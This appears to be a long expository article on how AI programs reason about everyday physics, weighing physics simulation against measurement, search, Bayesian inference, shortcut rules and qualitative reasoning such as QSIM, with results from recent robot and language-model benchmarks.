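A fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a four, and repeated throws will confirm it. Engineers call this kind of uncertainty aleatory, and they call uncertainty that comes from not knowing the facts epistemic. Davis and Marcus warn that there is often no reasonable way to assign probabilities to epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a program must estimate the chance that a cubic parcel will fit through an opening 15 centimetres wide, and all that is known about the parcel is that its sides are between 10 and 20 centimetres long. The program will estimate 50 per cent if it samples the side length uniformly from that range, but 34 per cent if it samples the volume uniformly between 1 and 8 litres. Both choices are consistent with the same limited information, and running more simulations will not remove the difference.

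Without new evidence, the simulation's answer reflects whichever distribution the programmer picked. Many statisticians would reply that a probability can express a degree of belief and that evidence will correct a poor starting choice, which is a strong argument when more evidence is expected.

Another option is to keep a range of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and to answer only when they all agree. Every parcel in this range will fit through a 25-centimetre opening. Checking only the largest possible parcel proves this, while random sampling could only suggest it.

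### The green object on the beach

The hardest case for sampling is an object that nobody can identify. Davis and Marcus describe someone on a beach who finds an oddly shaped green thing with some white stuff in a cavity in its top. The person cannot predict much about what will happen if they lift it with a hand on either side, but it is very unlikely that the white stuff will fly twenty feet into the air, and impossible that it will turn into a canary. A closer look allows further conclusions. Sharp edges suggest a stiff material that will keep its shape, and if the white stuff has a level surface and fills the cavity below that surface, it may well be a liquid.

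A vision-language model could suggest what the thing might be, perhaps a planter full of sand or a broken fishing float. A program could then simulate lifting each of these, and the white stuff would stay roughly where it was every time. This approach is reasonable and may often be good enough.

But the conclusion is more certain than the list, because it also holds for things that nobody thought to include, unless they contain a hidden store of energy such as a compressed spring. To rise twenty feet (6.1 metres), the white stuff would need an initial upward speed of √(2 × 9.8 × 6.1), or about 10.9 metres per second, and hands lifting a strange object move at perhaps a tenth of that speed.

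A program can add "something else" to its list of possibilities and give it a probability. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (Mabrok, 2026) does this for a simulated robot that opens doors and drawers in unfamiliar kitchens. A vision-language model proposes how each part moves and what might lock it. The robot gives these proposals nonzero starting probabilities, so that later measurements can overturn any of them. It also allows for the possibility that an unnoticed part is holding the drawer shut. The robot completed 80 per cent of its tasks, compared with 98 per cent when it knew every part in advance.

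The open-ended possibility of "something else" is useful there because it implies that pulling will not open the drawer and that it makes sense to look again. In a set of mixed scenes, a second look raised the number of successes from 284 to 329 out of 366. A physics engine can't use "something else" in a comparable way because it needs a shape and mass to start from.

### Measuring instead of sampling

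Sampling shows what could follow from uncertainty but does not reduce it, so it is often better to measure the missing quantity. In *PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to find the one empty can among four drink cans, two sealed and two open with straws in them. The arm weighed a can by lifting it 15 centimetres and comparing the load on its joints with the load when the gripper was empty. With Gemini 3.1 Pro planning the tests, the robot skipped the sealed cans, which were unlikely to be empty, and weighed only the two open ones. A version without this planning weighed all four.

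Assigning random masses to the two open cans would have left the robot with a 50-50 guess between them. Lin and colleagues also tried having vision-language models estimate the masses from a picture, but the models were misled by appearances and greatly overestimated the weight of the empty can.

Measurement is not always possible or safe. Nobody can weigh a table before choosing it, and prodding the tool on the scaffold might bring it down. A badly chosen measurement can also mislead. Mabrok considers drawers that have to be lifted before they will slide. If a drawer weighs 20 newtons and friction adds 5, raising it slowly takes 25 newtons, and upward pushes alone cannot show how much of that is friction. A robot that attributes all of it to friction will expect to lower the drawer by pushing down with 25 newtons, when it should be holding it up with 15. That is an error of 40 newtons, twice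 the drawer's weight. Letting the drawer sink slightly first would allow the robot to distinguish weight from friction.

A program has to recognise that it lacks information before it can measure anything. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated videos. One question in each pair had a definite answer. The other did not, because a wall hid the outcome, the video stopped before a tumbling die settled, or the question itself was unanswerable. The score was the share of answerable questions that a model got right, multiplied by how much more often it declined to answer the unanswerable questions than the answerable ones. A perfect model would score 1. The best score was 0.292 with ordinary instructions and 0.568 with instructions to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The models' readiness to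 guess therefore caused much of the failure.

Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, set a harder task, in which models had to decide whether to answer or to choose a further experiment. In one version, a block receives a fixed push and the question is whether it will slide past a mark. The distance is

d = J² / (2μgm²)

where J is the impulse of the push, μ the friction coefficient, g the acceleration of gravity and m the mass. The prompt gives two possible masses and two possible friction coefficients, and a picture of an earlier experiment shows which friction coefficient is correct. The table uses values from within the test's ranges: an impulse of 2 newton-seconds and a mark at 0.34 metres.

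| Friction coefficient | Distance if 1 kg (m) | Distance if 2 kg (m) | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.04 | 0.51 | Answer yes |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.17 | Measure the mass |

The correct decision doesn't depend on probabilities. The model should stop if all the remaining possibilities give the same answer, and otherwise buy the cheapest experiment that will settle the question. The test used 288 pairs of images like the two rows above. The images in each pair had the same question but different correct decisions, so a model that always stopped would be right on half the images but never on both images in a pair.

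Six open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, did very badly. When they had to respond immediately, none made both decisions correctly in more than 0.3 per cent of pairs, and they made the same choice for both images at least 95 per cent of the time. With brief written reasoning, the best model got both right in 5.9 per cent of pairs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.1 to 9.0. Each decision had five options: answer, measure the mass, measure the other property, measure both, or choose an irrelevant test. Random choices would get both right in 4 per cent of pairs, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

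The models also did poorly on the physics itself. When Saha and colleagues supplied both properties as numbers, leaving only a calculation and a yes-or-no answer, no model got much more than half the questions right, so the test cannot show how much of the failure came from choosing experiments badly. The test also included no large commercial models. The robot that skipped the sealed cans did use one, but everyday knowledge about cans was enough to narrow its choice, and it did not have to calculate whether another measurement could change the answer.

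## Questions that a computed trajectory answers badly or wastefully

A program with a perfect physics engine and a complete starting state could still compute only what happens next. Many everyday questions are about something else, such as what to do or why something happened. Davis and Marcus claim that simulation cannot answer some questions and answers others wastefully. A single search procedure that turns simulated runs into answers would refute the first claim, while the second depends on how much computation the alternative requires.

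### Planning

Suppose a planner must get water from a pitcher into an empty glass. A simulation engine can compute what happens if the pitcher tilts by a given amount in a given place, but it needs that motion as input, and the motion is what the planner has to find.

A program can search for a pouring motion by proposing one, simulating it, checking the glass and trying again. Blind search soon takes too long. If a motion has ten moves, each chosen from six (left, right, up, down, tilt forward, tilt back), there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible motions. At one second per run, trying them all would take almost two years. Davis and Marcus therefore thought it unrealistic to sample plans at random. They knew of one program that planned by simulation, for soccer and miniature golf, but it had only a few kinds of action to choose from.

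The best evidence against them comes from a computer game. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019), in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, describe Virtual Tools, in which a player tries to get a red object into a green area of a two-dimensional scene. The player chooses one of three unfamiliar shapes, places it somewhere and then watches gravity take over. If the attempt fails, the player resets the scene and tries again. The researchers also wrote a model that plays the game, called Sample, Simulate, Update:

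1. Sample: the model picks a tool at random and proposes placing it above or below one of the movable objects.
2. Simulate: it runs a game physics engine on the proposal four times, with random errors in the direction and force of collisions. The score is 1 minus the red object's closest distance to the goal, averaged over the runs and divided by its closest distance with no tool. If the object would get no nearer than 200 units by itself but gets within 50 with the tool, the score is 0.75.
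3. Update: it shifts later proposals towards tools and positions that scored well. Occasionally it makes a fresh proposal as in step 1, in case the search is stuck.

When a placement scores high enough, the model tries it in the game. If none has after about five proposals, it tries the best one so far. That makes roughly 20 runs between attempts. The model also learns from failed attempts.

Allen and colleagues compared the model with 94 people on 20 levels. People solved 81 per cent of levels on average and made 4.5 attempts per level, while the model made 4.2. Levels that were hard for people were mostly hard for the model too, with correlations across levels of 0.71 for the number of attempts and 0.86 for the share solved. On ten new levels, with 50 new players and without retuning the model, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.95. A network trained on 4,500 random levels, which proposed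 placements without simulating them, did barely better than chance.

Planning by simulation can work with very few runs, at least when the engine already has the right physics and the whole scene is in view. But the search succeeds because it starts with sensible proposals. On the first 20 levels, removing any one of the sampling rule, the simulation or the updating made the model significantly worse. Allen and colleagues describe a level in which one tool exactly fits a hole. Many people notice the match quickly, but the model could find it only by running simulations, and succeeded 10 per cent of the time. In another level, the player first has to catapult a ball over a barrier. The model managed this 8 per cent of the time because it could not work backwards from the goal to an intermediate step.

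The same division of labour works on a real robot. In *SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model proposed ten action sequences, ran each one in a physics engine and used the results to revise them up to three times. The seven tasks included stacking bowls, bending a rope into a U and pushing a carton without toppling it. The robot succeeded in 50 of 70 trials. It succeeded in only 10 when the model judged its proposals without simulation, and in 3 when random proposals replaced the model's, even with five times as many of them. Simulation clearly helped in these tasks, but it needed good proposals to test.

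Trained networks can supply many of these ideas directly. *ToolDex* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could tell from a scene which tools would do a job. In 80 per cent of cases, the best three models, including GPT-6 Astra, named the tool that a human demonstrator had used, without running a physics engine. The scoring was generous, since a model could list several tools.

### Causes and hidden properties

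Anyone who sees a bucket dripping slowly from the bottom can infer that it has a small hole. A simulation engine works in the other direction, starting with a bucket that has a hole and computing the drip. Davis and Marcus argue that to infer the hole from the drip, a program would need a supervisor that tried out large numbers of buckets with arbitrary alterations.

Smith and colleagues answer with Bayes' rule:

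P(cause given effect) ∝ P(effect given cause) × P(cause)

A physics engine can estimate how probable an observation is under each possible cause. Suppose 2 per cent of buckets have a small hole and 10 per cent are wet on the outside from rinsing. In simulations, a hole keeps the bucket dripping for ten minutes in 90 per cent of runs, and rinse water does so in 1 per cent. If a bucket drips for ten minutes, a hole is therefore (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.10), or 18 times, as likely to be the cause as rinse water.

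This is a sound way to compare explanations, but the reasoner must think of both first. *Mind Games* (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2017) defends the idea of a physics engine in the mind but calls finding the right hypotheses a "difficult and separate problem". The paper notes that people can judge fairly well whether a hidden attractor explains an object's path if somebody suggests it, but have more trouble thinking of it themselves. In the bucket example, a reasoner can infer the hole at once from the rule that water leaves a container only through an opening or over the rim.

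Hidden properties are easier because the list of candidates is often just a range of numbers. If a light wind blows a box away, the box must be light. A box starts to slide when the force of the wind exceeds friction:

½ρCAv² > μmg, so m < ρCAv² / (2μg)

The mass must be below about 80 grams if the air density ρ is 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the drag coefficient C is 1, the face area A is 0.06 square metres, the wind speed v is 3 metres per second and the friction coefficient μ is 0.4.

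A program could also find this limit by simulating boxes of different masses. Ten runs would narrow a range of one kilogram to about a gram if each run halved the range. But to search this way, the program must already know that any box heavier than one that stays put will also stay put.

Memory can sometimes replace a physics engine. Smith and colleagues report that a weighted average of 50 remembered collisions was enough to match people's accuracy in judging which of two colliding objects was heavier. They doubt that memory could work for block towers, which can be arranged in too many ways.

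### Design and comparison

Davis and Marcus imagine someone designing a terrarium for a pet toad. It cannot be sealed, or the toad will suffocate, and it cannot be open at the top, or the toad will jump out. It must also have a flat bottom, fit on the window sill, and let the owner put in food and clean it. The designer can identify these constraints before there is a particular terrarium to simulate.

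Search can help here too. *VLMgineer* (2025) describes a system in which a vision-language model writes code for a robot's tool and the motion for using it, and evolutionary search improves both. On a set of everyday tasks, its designs did better than existing human-made tools. However, a search improves only what its test measures. An engine that doesn't model air would rate a sealed glass box as an excellent terrarium, so the requirement that the animals can breathe has to come from outside the engine.

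Simulation is also poorly suited to establishing general comparisons. Making an object heavier makes it harder to lift, whatever it weighs. Simulating lifts at 5 and 6 kilograms shows this only for those two weights, and a thousand more simulations would still not cover every case. The general conclusion follows directly from the fact that the force needed to hold an object up is proportional to its mass. Researchers in qualitative reasoning have developed formal methods for such comparisons.

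The word "cannot" is therefore accurate for a single forward run, but it is too strong for planning, explanation and design when a search program can run the physics engine repeatedly. It is still accurate for general comparisons, because no number of runs establishes a general rule.

### Quick inferences

Many questions that simulation can answer can also be answered more directly. We can tell without simulating the spill that coffee spilled in one office will not end up in another. A cyclist carrying a half-full, closed canteen on a bumpy road has no reason to work out how the water splashes. Davis and Marcus list several kinds of rule that apply a known result to a new case. The right-hand column adds a condition under which each rule would fail.

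| Kind of rule | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance in time and place | A mechanism that worked at home on Monday works at the office on Tuesday | It broke on the way |
| Invariance in size | Large gears turn in the same way as small ones | The question is whether they will bend |
| Approximation | A jug much like a one-gallon jug holds about a gallon | The exact amount matters |
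| Ordering | A toy that fits in a box fits in a larger box | The second box has more volume but is too short |
| Decomposition | Two systems that do not interact can be treated separately | Something connects them |

Using a rule can take much less computation than running a simulation. In a box of 10 objects, 45 pairs could collide, and in a box of 100, 4,950 could. Shaking the box hard adds to the computation a simulation needs, but applying the rule that things stay in a closed container takes the same effort every time. People find such shortcuts for themselves. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took longer to judge longer chains of gears, until they discovered a rule. One rule that works is that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so the first and ninth turn the same way.

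An advantage of simulation is that one engine handles coffee, canteens and gears, while each shortcut covers a narrow range of questions and has exceptions. Doubling every dimension of a gear multiplies its weight by eight but the cross-section of its teeth by only four, so a rule about how gears turn is not a safe guide to their strength. Computing time is also cheap, so wasting a second of it may not matter. The waste matters more when a program must answer thousands of questions, or when the extra precision introduces an error, as when a resting can flew out of its basket in a PhysX simulation.

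### Irrelevant detail

In another of Davis and Marcus's examples, a family pours lemonade from a thermos at a country fair while a Ferris wheel turns, touts shout and hot dogs grill nearby. Almost none of the activity around the family affects the lemonade. The person who sets up a simulation normally leaves out the irrelevant activity, but a general reasoner has to exclude it itself.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) explains why choosing beforehand which objects to simulate is paradoxical. To know exactly how much an object matters, a program would have to run the full simulation with everything in it, which takes more computation than including everything from the start.

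Their alternative chooses which objects to include while the simulation runs. For a ball dropping through a set of obstacles, the model starts with only the ball and the floor. After each step, it checks the picture around the simulated ball, out to 4 per cent of the scene's width, and adds any obstacle it finds there. It gradually removes obstacles that are no longer needed. A simulation like this would never include the Ferris wheel because the lemonade never gets near it.

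The researchers tested the model against people's memory of the obstacles. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball but didn't change which of five bins it landed in. Others strongly affected which bin it landed in, but the ball hit them in only about half of the simulated runs. As the model predicted, people remembered obstacles on the ball's path well, even when those obstacles didn't change the result. People's memory had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's, and −0.65 with that of a rival model that kept only obstacles worth including.

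This is a good solution for static scenes in which objects affect each other only when close. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks also involved one moving object, named in the instructions, and a handful of relevant obstacles. At the fair, a football flying towards the thermos would be far from the lemonade until just before it hit. The program would also need a way to determine that the question is about the lemonade. The method selects whole objects rather than individual properties, so it would not help a program ignore the monogram on a bolt.

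### Knowledge that is not about physics

An observer could estimate the direction and speed of a baseball pitch and simulate its flight. Suppose the ball seems to be heading for the middle of home plate, but the estimate of its sideways direction has a standard error of 2 degrees. Over 17 metres, this becomes an error of about 59 centimetres. The plate is 43 centimetres wide, so the simulated ball passes over it in only 28 per cent of runs.

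Davis and Marcus point out that the pitcher's known accuracy is a better guide. If the pitcher's throws scatter around the middle of the plate with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, 61 per cent of them pass over it. Knowing the state of play can improve the forecast further, because it affects whether the pitcher will risk throwing wide of the strike zone.

A simulation can use this knowledge by drawing its starting directions from both the pitcher's record and the observation, which raises the figure to 65 per cent. Simulation therefore need not fail here, but most of the useful information can come from outside physics. In this example, computing the ball's path adds only four percentage points.

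### Extremes of scale

A person looking at Polaris, the North Star, stops seeing it on closing their eyes. Davis and Marcus ask what it would take to establish this by simulating light. They put Polaris 433 light-years away, which is 4.1 × 10¹⁸ metres. If a photon, a particle of light, leaves the star in a random direction, its chance of meeting a pupil of one square centimetre is the pupil's share of a sphere of that radius:

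10⁻⁴ / (4π × (4.1 × 10¹⁸)²) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁴³

A program would have to simulate about 2 × 10⁴² photons for each one that arrived. The paper gives the chance of a photon arriving as 3 × 10⁻⁴², which is about six times too high.

The program could instead simulate a photon aimed straight at the eye. To be sure of detecting an eyelid one millimetre thick, it would have to move the photon one millimetre at a time, which takes 4.1 × 10²¹ steps. At a billion steps per second, simulating one photon would take 130,000 years. Davis and Marcus give the number of steps as 10²⁰, which is about 40 times too low. Both corrections strengthen their argument.

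Graphics programmers would not simulate light this way. Ray tracing follows lines backwards from the eye and calculates directly where each one first meets a surface. If the eye is closed, that surface is the eyelid, and the calculation ends at once. The huge numbers therefore rule out only a particular way of simulating. Davis and Marcus accept that a program could represent only the moments when something interesting happens, but reply that choosing those moments is then most of the task. Once a program has the rules that light travels in straight lines and does not pass through eyelids, very little is left to simulate.

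The same problem occurs in milder form in everyday life. Someone starting a 3,000-mile drive turns a key through about a centimetre, so the two distances differ by a factor of 5 × 10⁸. A physics engine could simulate the key turning and then skip most of the drive, provided that it had some way to determine where to resume.

### Things that stay the same

Two towers of blocks stand well apart on the floor, and someone drops a block on tower A. An onlooker knows immediately that tower B will be unaffected. The simplest physics engine has to calculate the forces on every block in B at every time step, even though they always cancel. If B has ten blocks and A takes two seconds to collapse, an engine with one-millisecond steps makes 20,000 block calculations that all give the same result. Davis and Marcus see this as a case of the frame problem, the difficulty of reasoning efficiently about what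 does not change. They therefore see the problem in simulation, which might seem to escape it, as well as in logical approaches to AI, which have struggled with it since the 1960s.

Game engines put resting objects to sleep, leaving them out of the calculation until something hits them. Ullman and colleagues count this shortcut among the features that a mental engine might share. The robotics engines MuJoCo and Genesis also offer it, but leave it off unless the user turns it on. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2025) lists a preliminary version as a major new feature in December of that year. Genesis' documentation page *Hibernation* explains that when sleeping is on, the amount of computation per step depends on the number of objects awake instead of the total.

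The engine first divides the scene into islands, groups of objects linked by contacts or joints. Forces cannot pass from one island to another. The engine puts an island to sleep when everything in it has moved very slowly for several steps in a row. Waiting several steps prevents some mistakes, such as putting a ball to sleep when it is momentarily still at the top of its flight. The ball stays below Genesis's default threshold of 2 millimetres per second for only 0.4 milliseconds, less than one typical time step.

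For two towers on the floor, this removes nearly all the repeated work. The engine still has to check whether blocks falling from A reach B, but a careful person would too. In effect, programmers have built the decomposition rule into the engine.

But this shortcut depends on contact and stillness, and an object can be irrelevant to a question even if it is moving or touches something that moves. If both towers stand on a heavy table that can move, MuJoCo treats all three as a single island because each tower touches the table, so a block landing on A also keeps B awake. An onlooker would still say at once that a small block won't disturb B. The Ferris wheel at the fair never sleeps because it keeps turning, although it has no effect on how to pour the lemonade.

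## Qualitative reasoning about directions of change

Someone who expects a heavy table to stay still when a small block lands on it has compared two quantities without measuring either. Many everyday questions require only this kind of judgment. A child about to knock over a tower of blocks wants to know that it will fall with a clatter, as Davis and Marcus remark, and does not need to know where each block will land. Qualitative reasoning is a method for making such judgments. For example, a program can use the fact that a fuller bathtub drains faster without a formula for the drain.

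### Arithmetic with signs

De Kleer and Brown (1984), in *A qualitative physics based on confluences*, wanted a physics far simpler than the classical one that would still keep important concepts such as oscillation and momentum. They usually allowed a quantity only three values: positive, zero and negative. Their central tool was the confluence, an equation in which only the signs have to balance. Brown and de Kleer (1984), in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, give this one for a valve:

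∂P + ∂A − ∂Q = 0

P is the pressure across the valve, A is the area open to the flow, Q is the flow, and ∂ marks the direction of change in each. The confluence holds if all three terms are zero, or if at least one is positive and at least one is negative. Suppose the valve opens wider but the flow stays the same. Then ∂A is positive and ∂Q is zero, so ∂P must be negative, and the pressure is falling whatever the size of the valve.

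Signs add up as follows.

| | Add + | Add 0 | Add − |
|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | + | ? |
| **0** | + | 0 | − |
| **−** | ? | − | − |

The question marks are the method's main weakness. The sum of a positive and a negative quantity can be positive, zero or negative, depending on their magnitudes, which signs do not record.

*Towards Explainable Inference about Object Motion using Qualitative Reasoning* (Ge, Renz and Hua, 2018) uses this arithmetic to work out which push set a group of blocks moving. It gives each force a sign (positive, negative or zero) along each of three axes, which makes 27 combinations. The paper proves that the search cannot miss the real explanation if the candidate forces include the real ones. But signs can leave the direction of a sum undetermined. If one force points up, left and forwards and another points down, right and backwards, their sum could have any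 of the 27 combinations.

When the signs allowed several behaviours, Brown and de Kleer's program ENVISION produced all of them. They ran it on hundreds of electronic, hydraulic and other devices, and proposed a strict test for its predictions. Every device with the given structure had to behave in one of the predicted ways, and every predicted behaviour had to belong to some possible device.

Brown and de Kleer also warned against building the answer into the model. A rule that current flows whenever a switch is on works for most office lights, but it fails when a second switch in the same circuit is off. A model of a part should therefore not presuppose how the whole device works. They conceded that nobody can describe a device without some assumptions, so their method still leaves the problem of choosing an idealization.

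### Landmarks and processes

Signs compare a quantity only with zero, but many everyday thresholds are not zero. Forbus (1984), in *Qualitative Process Theory*, gives the example of a kettle on a lit stove. A program that tracks only directions of change can infer that the water is getting hotter, but without the boiling point it cannot infer that the water will boil.

A landmark value is one at which something important changes, such as a boiling point or the height of a tub's rim. A quantity space is the set of landmarks for a quantity and what is known about their order. Forbus argues that landmarks make more useful distinctions than arbitrary numerical ranges do. If a program represents the temperature of some water as between 70 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit, extending the range to 85 makes no important difference, but extending it to 220 does because the water might then be boiling.

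Forbus built his theory around processes, such as heat flow and boiling, which usually start or stop when the order of two quantities changes. Heat flows into the water while the stove is hotter than the water, and boiling starts when the water reaches its boiling point. If the container is sealed, the pressure can then rise until the container bursts. A program can infer that the container might burst without knowing its size or the strength of the flame.

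The links in such a chain are monotonic influences. One quantity has a monotonic influence on another if increasing it always pushes the other up or always pushes it down, other things being equal. For instance, water level has a positive influence on the flow through a drain, and friction has a negative influence on a sliding block's speed.

Forbus also used processes to address the frame problem. He adopted Patrick Hayes's idea of a history, a description of an object that extends through time but covers only a limited region of space. Objects can interact only where their histories meet, so someone building a clock in a basement can ignore the furnace in the corner unless it explodes. Likewise, a program could leave the Ferris wheel out of its reasoning about the lemonade. But histories can meet without any interaction that matters. A steel ball dropped through a flame falls as it would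 without the flame, and a program needs a theory of processes to work that out.

### A tub with an open drain

Kuipers considers a tank that water flows into at a constant rate and also drains out of, like a bathtub with the tap on and the plug out. His program, QSIM, derives every possible sequence of events.

The model has four quantities: the amount of water, the inflow, the outflow and the net inflow. The landmarks for the amount are zero and full. Four rules connect the quantities:

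- The outflow rises with the amount of water, and is zero when the tub is empty.
- The net inflow is the inflow minus the outflow.
- The amount changes at a rate equal to the net inflow.
- The inflow is positive and constant.

Suppose the tub is empty and someone has just turned on the tap. The outflow is zero, so the net inflow equals the inflow, which is positive, and the amount of water rises. As it rises, the outflow rises too, and since the inflow is constant, the net inflow falls.

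This continues until a quantity reaches a landmark. There are three possible outcomes: the amount reaches full first, the net inflow reaches zero first, or both happen at the same time.

| Quantity | While filling | Balance below the rim | Balance at the rim | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Between zero and full, rising | Between zero and full, steady | Full, steady | Full, rising |
| Outflow | Positive, rising | Positive, steady | Positive, steady | Positive, rising |
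| Net inflow | Positive, falling | Zero, steady | Zero, steady | Positive, falling |

The water cannot rise past its balance point and then drop back. When the net inflow is zero, the amount is steady, so the outflow is steady and the net inflow stays at zero. (In theory, the water comes ever closer to the balance point without quite reaching it. QSIM handles this by allowing infinity as a point in time.)

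No step used a number other than zero, so the conclusions hold for a bath, a kitchen sink or a leaking rain barrel, and for any drain whose outflow rises with the water level. The rules also imply that opening the tap further raises the water level at balance. Outflow equals inflow at balance, so a larger inflow requires a larger outflow, which only a higher water level can produce.

### What the tub model leaves open

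The method cannot determine which of the three outcomes will occur, and someone who wants to leave the bathroom needs to know. A numerical simulation would give an answer. Suppose two tubs fit the same qualitative description, and each holds 100 litres and has a tap that supplies 6 litres a minute. In the first, the drain removes a tenth of the water each minute, and the amount settles at 60 litres. In the second, the drain removes a twentieth. Inflow and outflow would balance only at 120 litres, so the tub overflows after about 36 minutes.

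The list of outcomes also lacks probabilities. Balance exactly at the rim would take a remarkable coincidence, but the list doesn't mark it as less likely than overflow.

But the missing fact is only whether a full tub drains faster or slower than the tap fills it. If it drains faster, the water settles below the rim, and if it drains slower, the tub overflows. A person who has seen this tub nearly full with the tap running may already know which is the case.

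Rough numbers can also determine which outcome occurs. In Kuipers's example, the tank holds between 80 and 100 units, the inflow is between 4 and 8 units, and the outflow at each level lies between two known curves. The program calculated that the tank would reach balance at between 5.15 and 56.7 units, which is always below full, and so ruled out the other two outcomes. It could not put an upper limit on how long reaching balance would take. Like the check on the largest possible parcel, the calculation covers every case in the given ranges without assigning probabilities to them.

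### Real behaviours and spurious ones

Kuipers proved in 1986 that QSIM never misses a real behaviour. If an ordinary differential equation fits the rules and the starting state, its solution follows one of the paths in QSIM's graph. This is because QSIM first lists every change that continuity allows for each quantity. A rising amount, for example, cannot jump past "full" or start to fall without first being steady. QSIM then deletes only the combinations of changes that contradict a rule.

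Random sampling has no such guarantee. It could miss the danger to the person under the scaffold, but QSIM would keep that outcome on its list if the model included its cause. A model may leave out a cause, however. The tub model, for example, does not allow for a person climbing in, which could make the tub overflow even if the tap and drain were in balance.

Some paths in the graph may be spurious, meaning that no real system could follow them, so the guarantee does not hold in reverse. Kuipers demonstrated this with a weight that is attached to a spring and slides without friction. The rules are that velocity is the rate of change of position, acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, and the spring pulls harder the further the weight is from its resting position.

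Suppose the weight starts at the resting position with a certain speed. As it completes one full oscillation, its position and speed both approach their starting values. The rules do not determine which it reaches first, so QSIM lists three possibilities: the oscillation stays the same size, shrinks or grows. Only the first can happen, because without friction the weight's energy is constant and it must return at its original speed.

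While a numerical state holds enough information to get this right, apart from calculation errors like those of the explicit Euler rule, the phrase "approaching the original speed" does not. Adding conservation of energy as a rule removes the false paths, but in 1986 Kuipers knew of no general way for a program to derive such a rule.

Later versions could derive energy terms for some models. But Yilmaz and Say (2006), in *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation*, report a proof that no simulator using QSIM's vocabulary can always predict all the real behaviours and no spurious ones. The second half of Brown and de Kleer's strict test is therefore impossible to meet in general with that vocabulary.

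As a result, if no path in the graph includes an overflow, then no tub that fits the description can overflow, but a path that includes one does not prove that an overflow is possible.

Spurious behaviours also multiply. The steady oscillation closes into a loop, but the same choice recurs in the other two branches. If each open branch leads to two open branches after every oscillation, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, open histories after ten oscillations, all of them spurious.

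### One state after another

QSIM runs much the same loop as the program for the falling ball. Kuipers points out that numerical and qualitative simulation both derive each state from the previous one. The tub's starting state is also complete at the qualitative level, since every quantity in the model has a qualitative value.

Qualitative reasoning therefore differs from numerical simulation partly in precision. "Between zero and full, and rising" covers infinitely many numerical states, whereas a physics engine must start from one of them. Some methods fall between the two. Kuipers reports that if the numerical ranges narrow towards single values and the time intervals shrink towards zero, the qualitative prediction converges on the numerical solution.

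Qualitative reasoning also differs in kind from simulation, because a qualitative graph can be used to prove something about every tub that fits the description, which a single trajectory cannot. Some qualitative inferences also involve no steps in time. The valve's confluence relates simultaneous changes, and comparing two tap settings does not require simulating the filling of either tub.

Davis and Marcus's objection to simulation about missing information is strong against a program that needs exact numbers, but much weaker against stepwise projection in general, because QSIM projects states forward from very little information.

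### Engineering uses

In *A view on qualitative physics*, de Kleer (1993) described the subject as a large and active area of artificial intelligence. Most of its practical successes involved machines. Engineers used qualitative models to analyse failures and diagnose faults in vehicles, and to generate control software for photocopiers. *Qualitative Reasoning*, a survey of the field, also mentions commercial software that supervises the curing of composite materials, and dates the first known product designed with these techniques to 1994.

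Qualitative reasoning suits fault analysis because a fault often changes a machine in ways nobody has measured. Kuipers describes a monitoring system called MIMIC that follows several explanations at once. If the water in a tub rises above its usual level, for instance, the drain may be partly blocked or the tap may be supplying more than before. MIMIC would run a model of each possibility alongside a model of the normal tub, and drop any model that later readings contradicted. Kuipers contrasts this with operators who keep a single explanation for too long, as in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

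Use of these methods remained limited. In a review of qualitative simulation, de Jong writes that spurious behaviours and the explosive growth in the number of predictions "seriously compromised" its application to realistic problems in science and engineering. Kuipers was more optimistic in 2001, arguing that newer techniques had in principle solved the growth problem by dropping distinctions that did not matter, such as the order of two unrelated events. But he accepted that the graph of predicted behaviours for a complex model could still be very large, and that people often had to build the models by hand.

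For household objects, shape is a further obstacle. The tub is a good example because a single number, the amount of water, describes most of what matters. Signs and orderings are a poor way to describe whether a chair will fit through a doorway if someone tilts it. Ge and colleagues point out that QSIM did not represent contact between the surfaces of objects, and in 2018 they knew of no earlier qualitative theory for the motion of solid objects in three dimensions.

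### Language models on qualitative problems

Language models might seem suited to this kind of reasoning, since everyday language is full of phrases such as "the more water, the faster it drains". In *MechReasoner*, Gusicuma and Freitas (2026) tested whether language models can carry out the formal version. They built a qualitative simulator based on confluences and used it to generate 1,120 items and their answers, covering 18 electrical, mechanical and thermal mechanisms. None of the 341 states and transitions observed in 72 numerical runs contradicted the simulator, although such runs cannot confirm every behaviour it allows.

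The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, answered 60.9 per cent of the items correctly. OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 came second with 32.2 per cent. When Gusicuma and Freitas sorted the items of each type into four levels of complexity, GPT-5.5's score fell from 76.1 per cent at the lowest level to 38.0 per cent at the highest. Complex items also tend to have longer prompts and answers, but across the nine models length explained only part of the decline.

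An item counted as correct only if the whole answer was right. The table shows how GPT-5.5 did on each type of item, with and without partial credit.

| What the model had to determine | Whole answer right (%) | Partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which combinations of component states are possible | 79.7 | 98.4 |
| Which changes of component state can occur | 78.0 | 88.3 |
| How many steps in some derivations are wrong | 75.4 | 75.4 |
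| Which repair plans work | 62.5 | 87.3 |
| Which sequences of events could happen | 36.0 | 89.2 |
| Which claims hold in every case | 23.1 | 65.6 |

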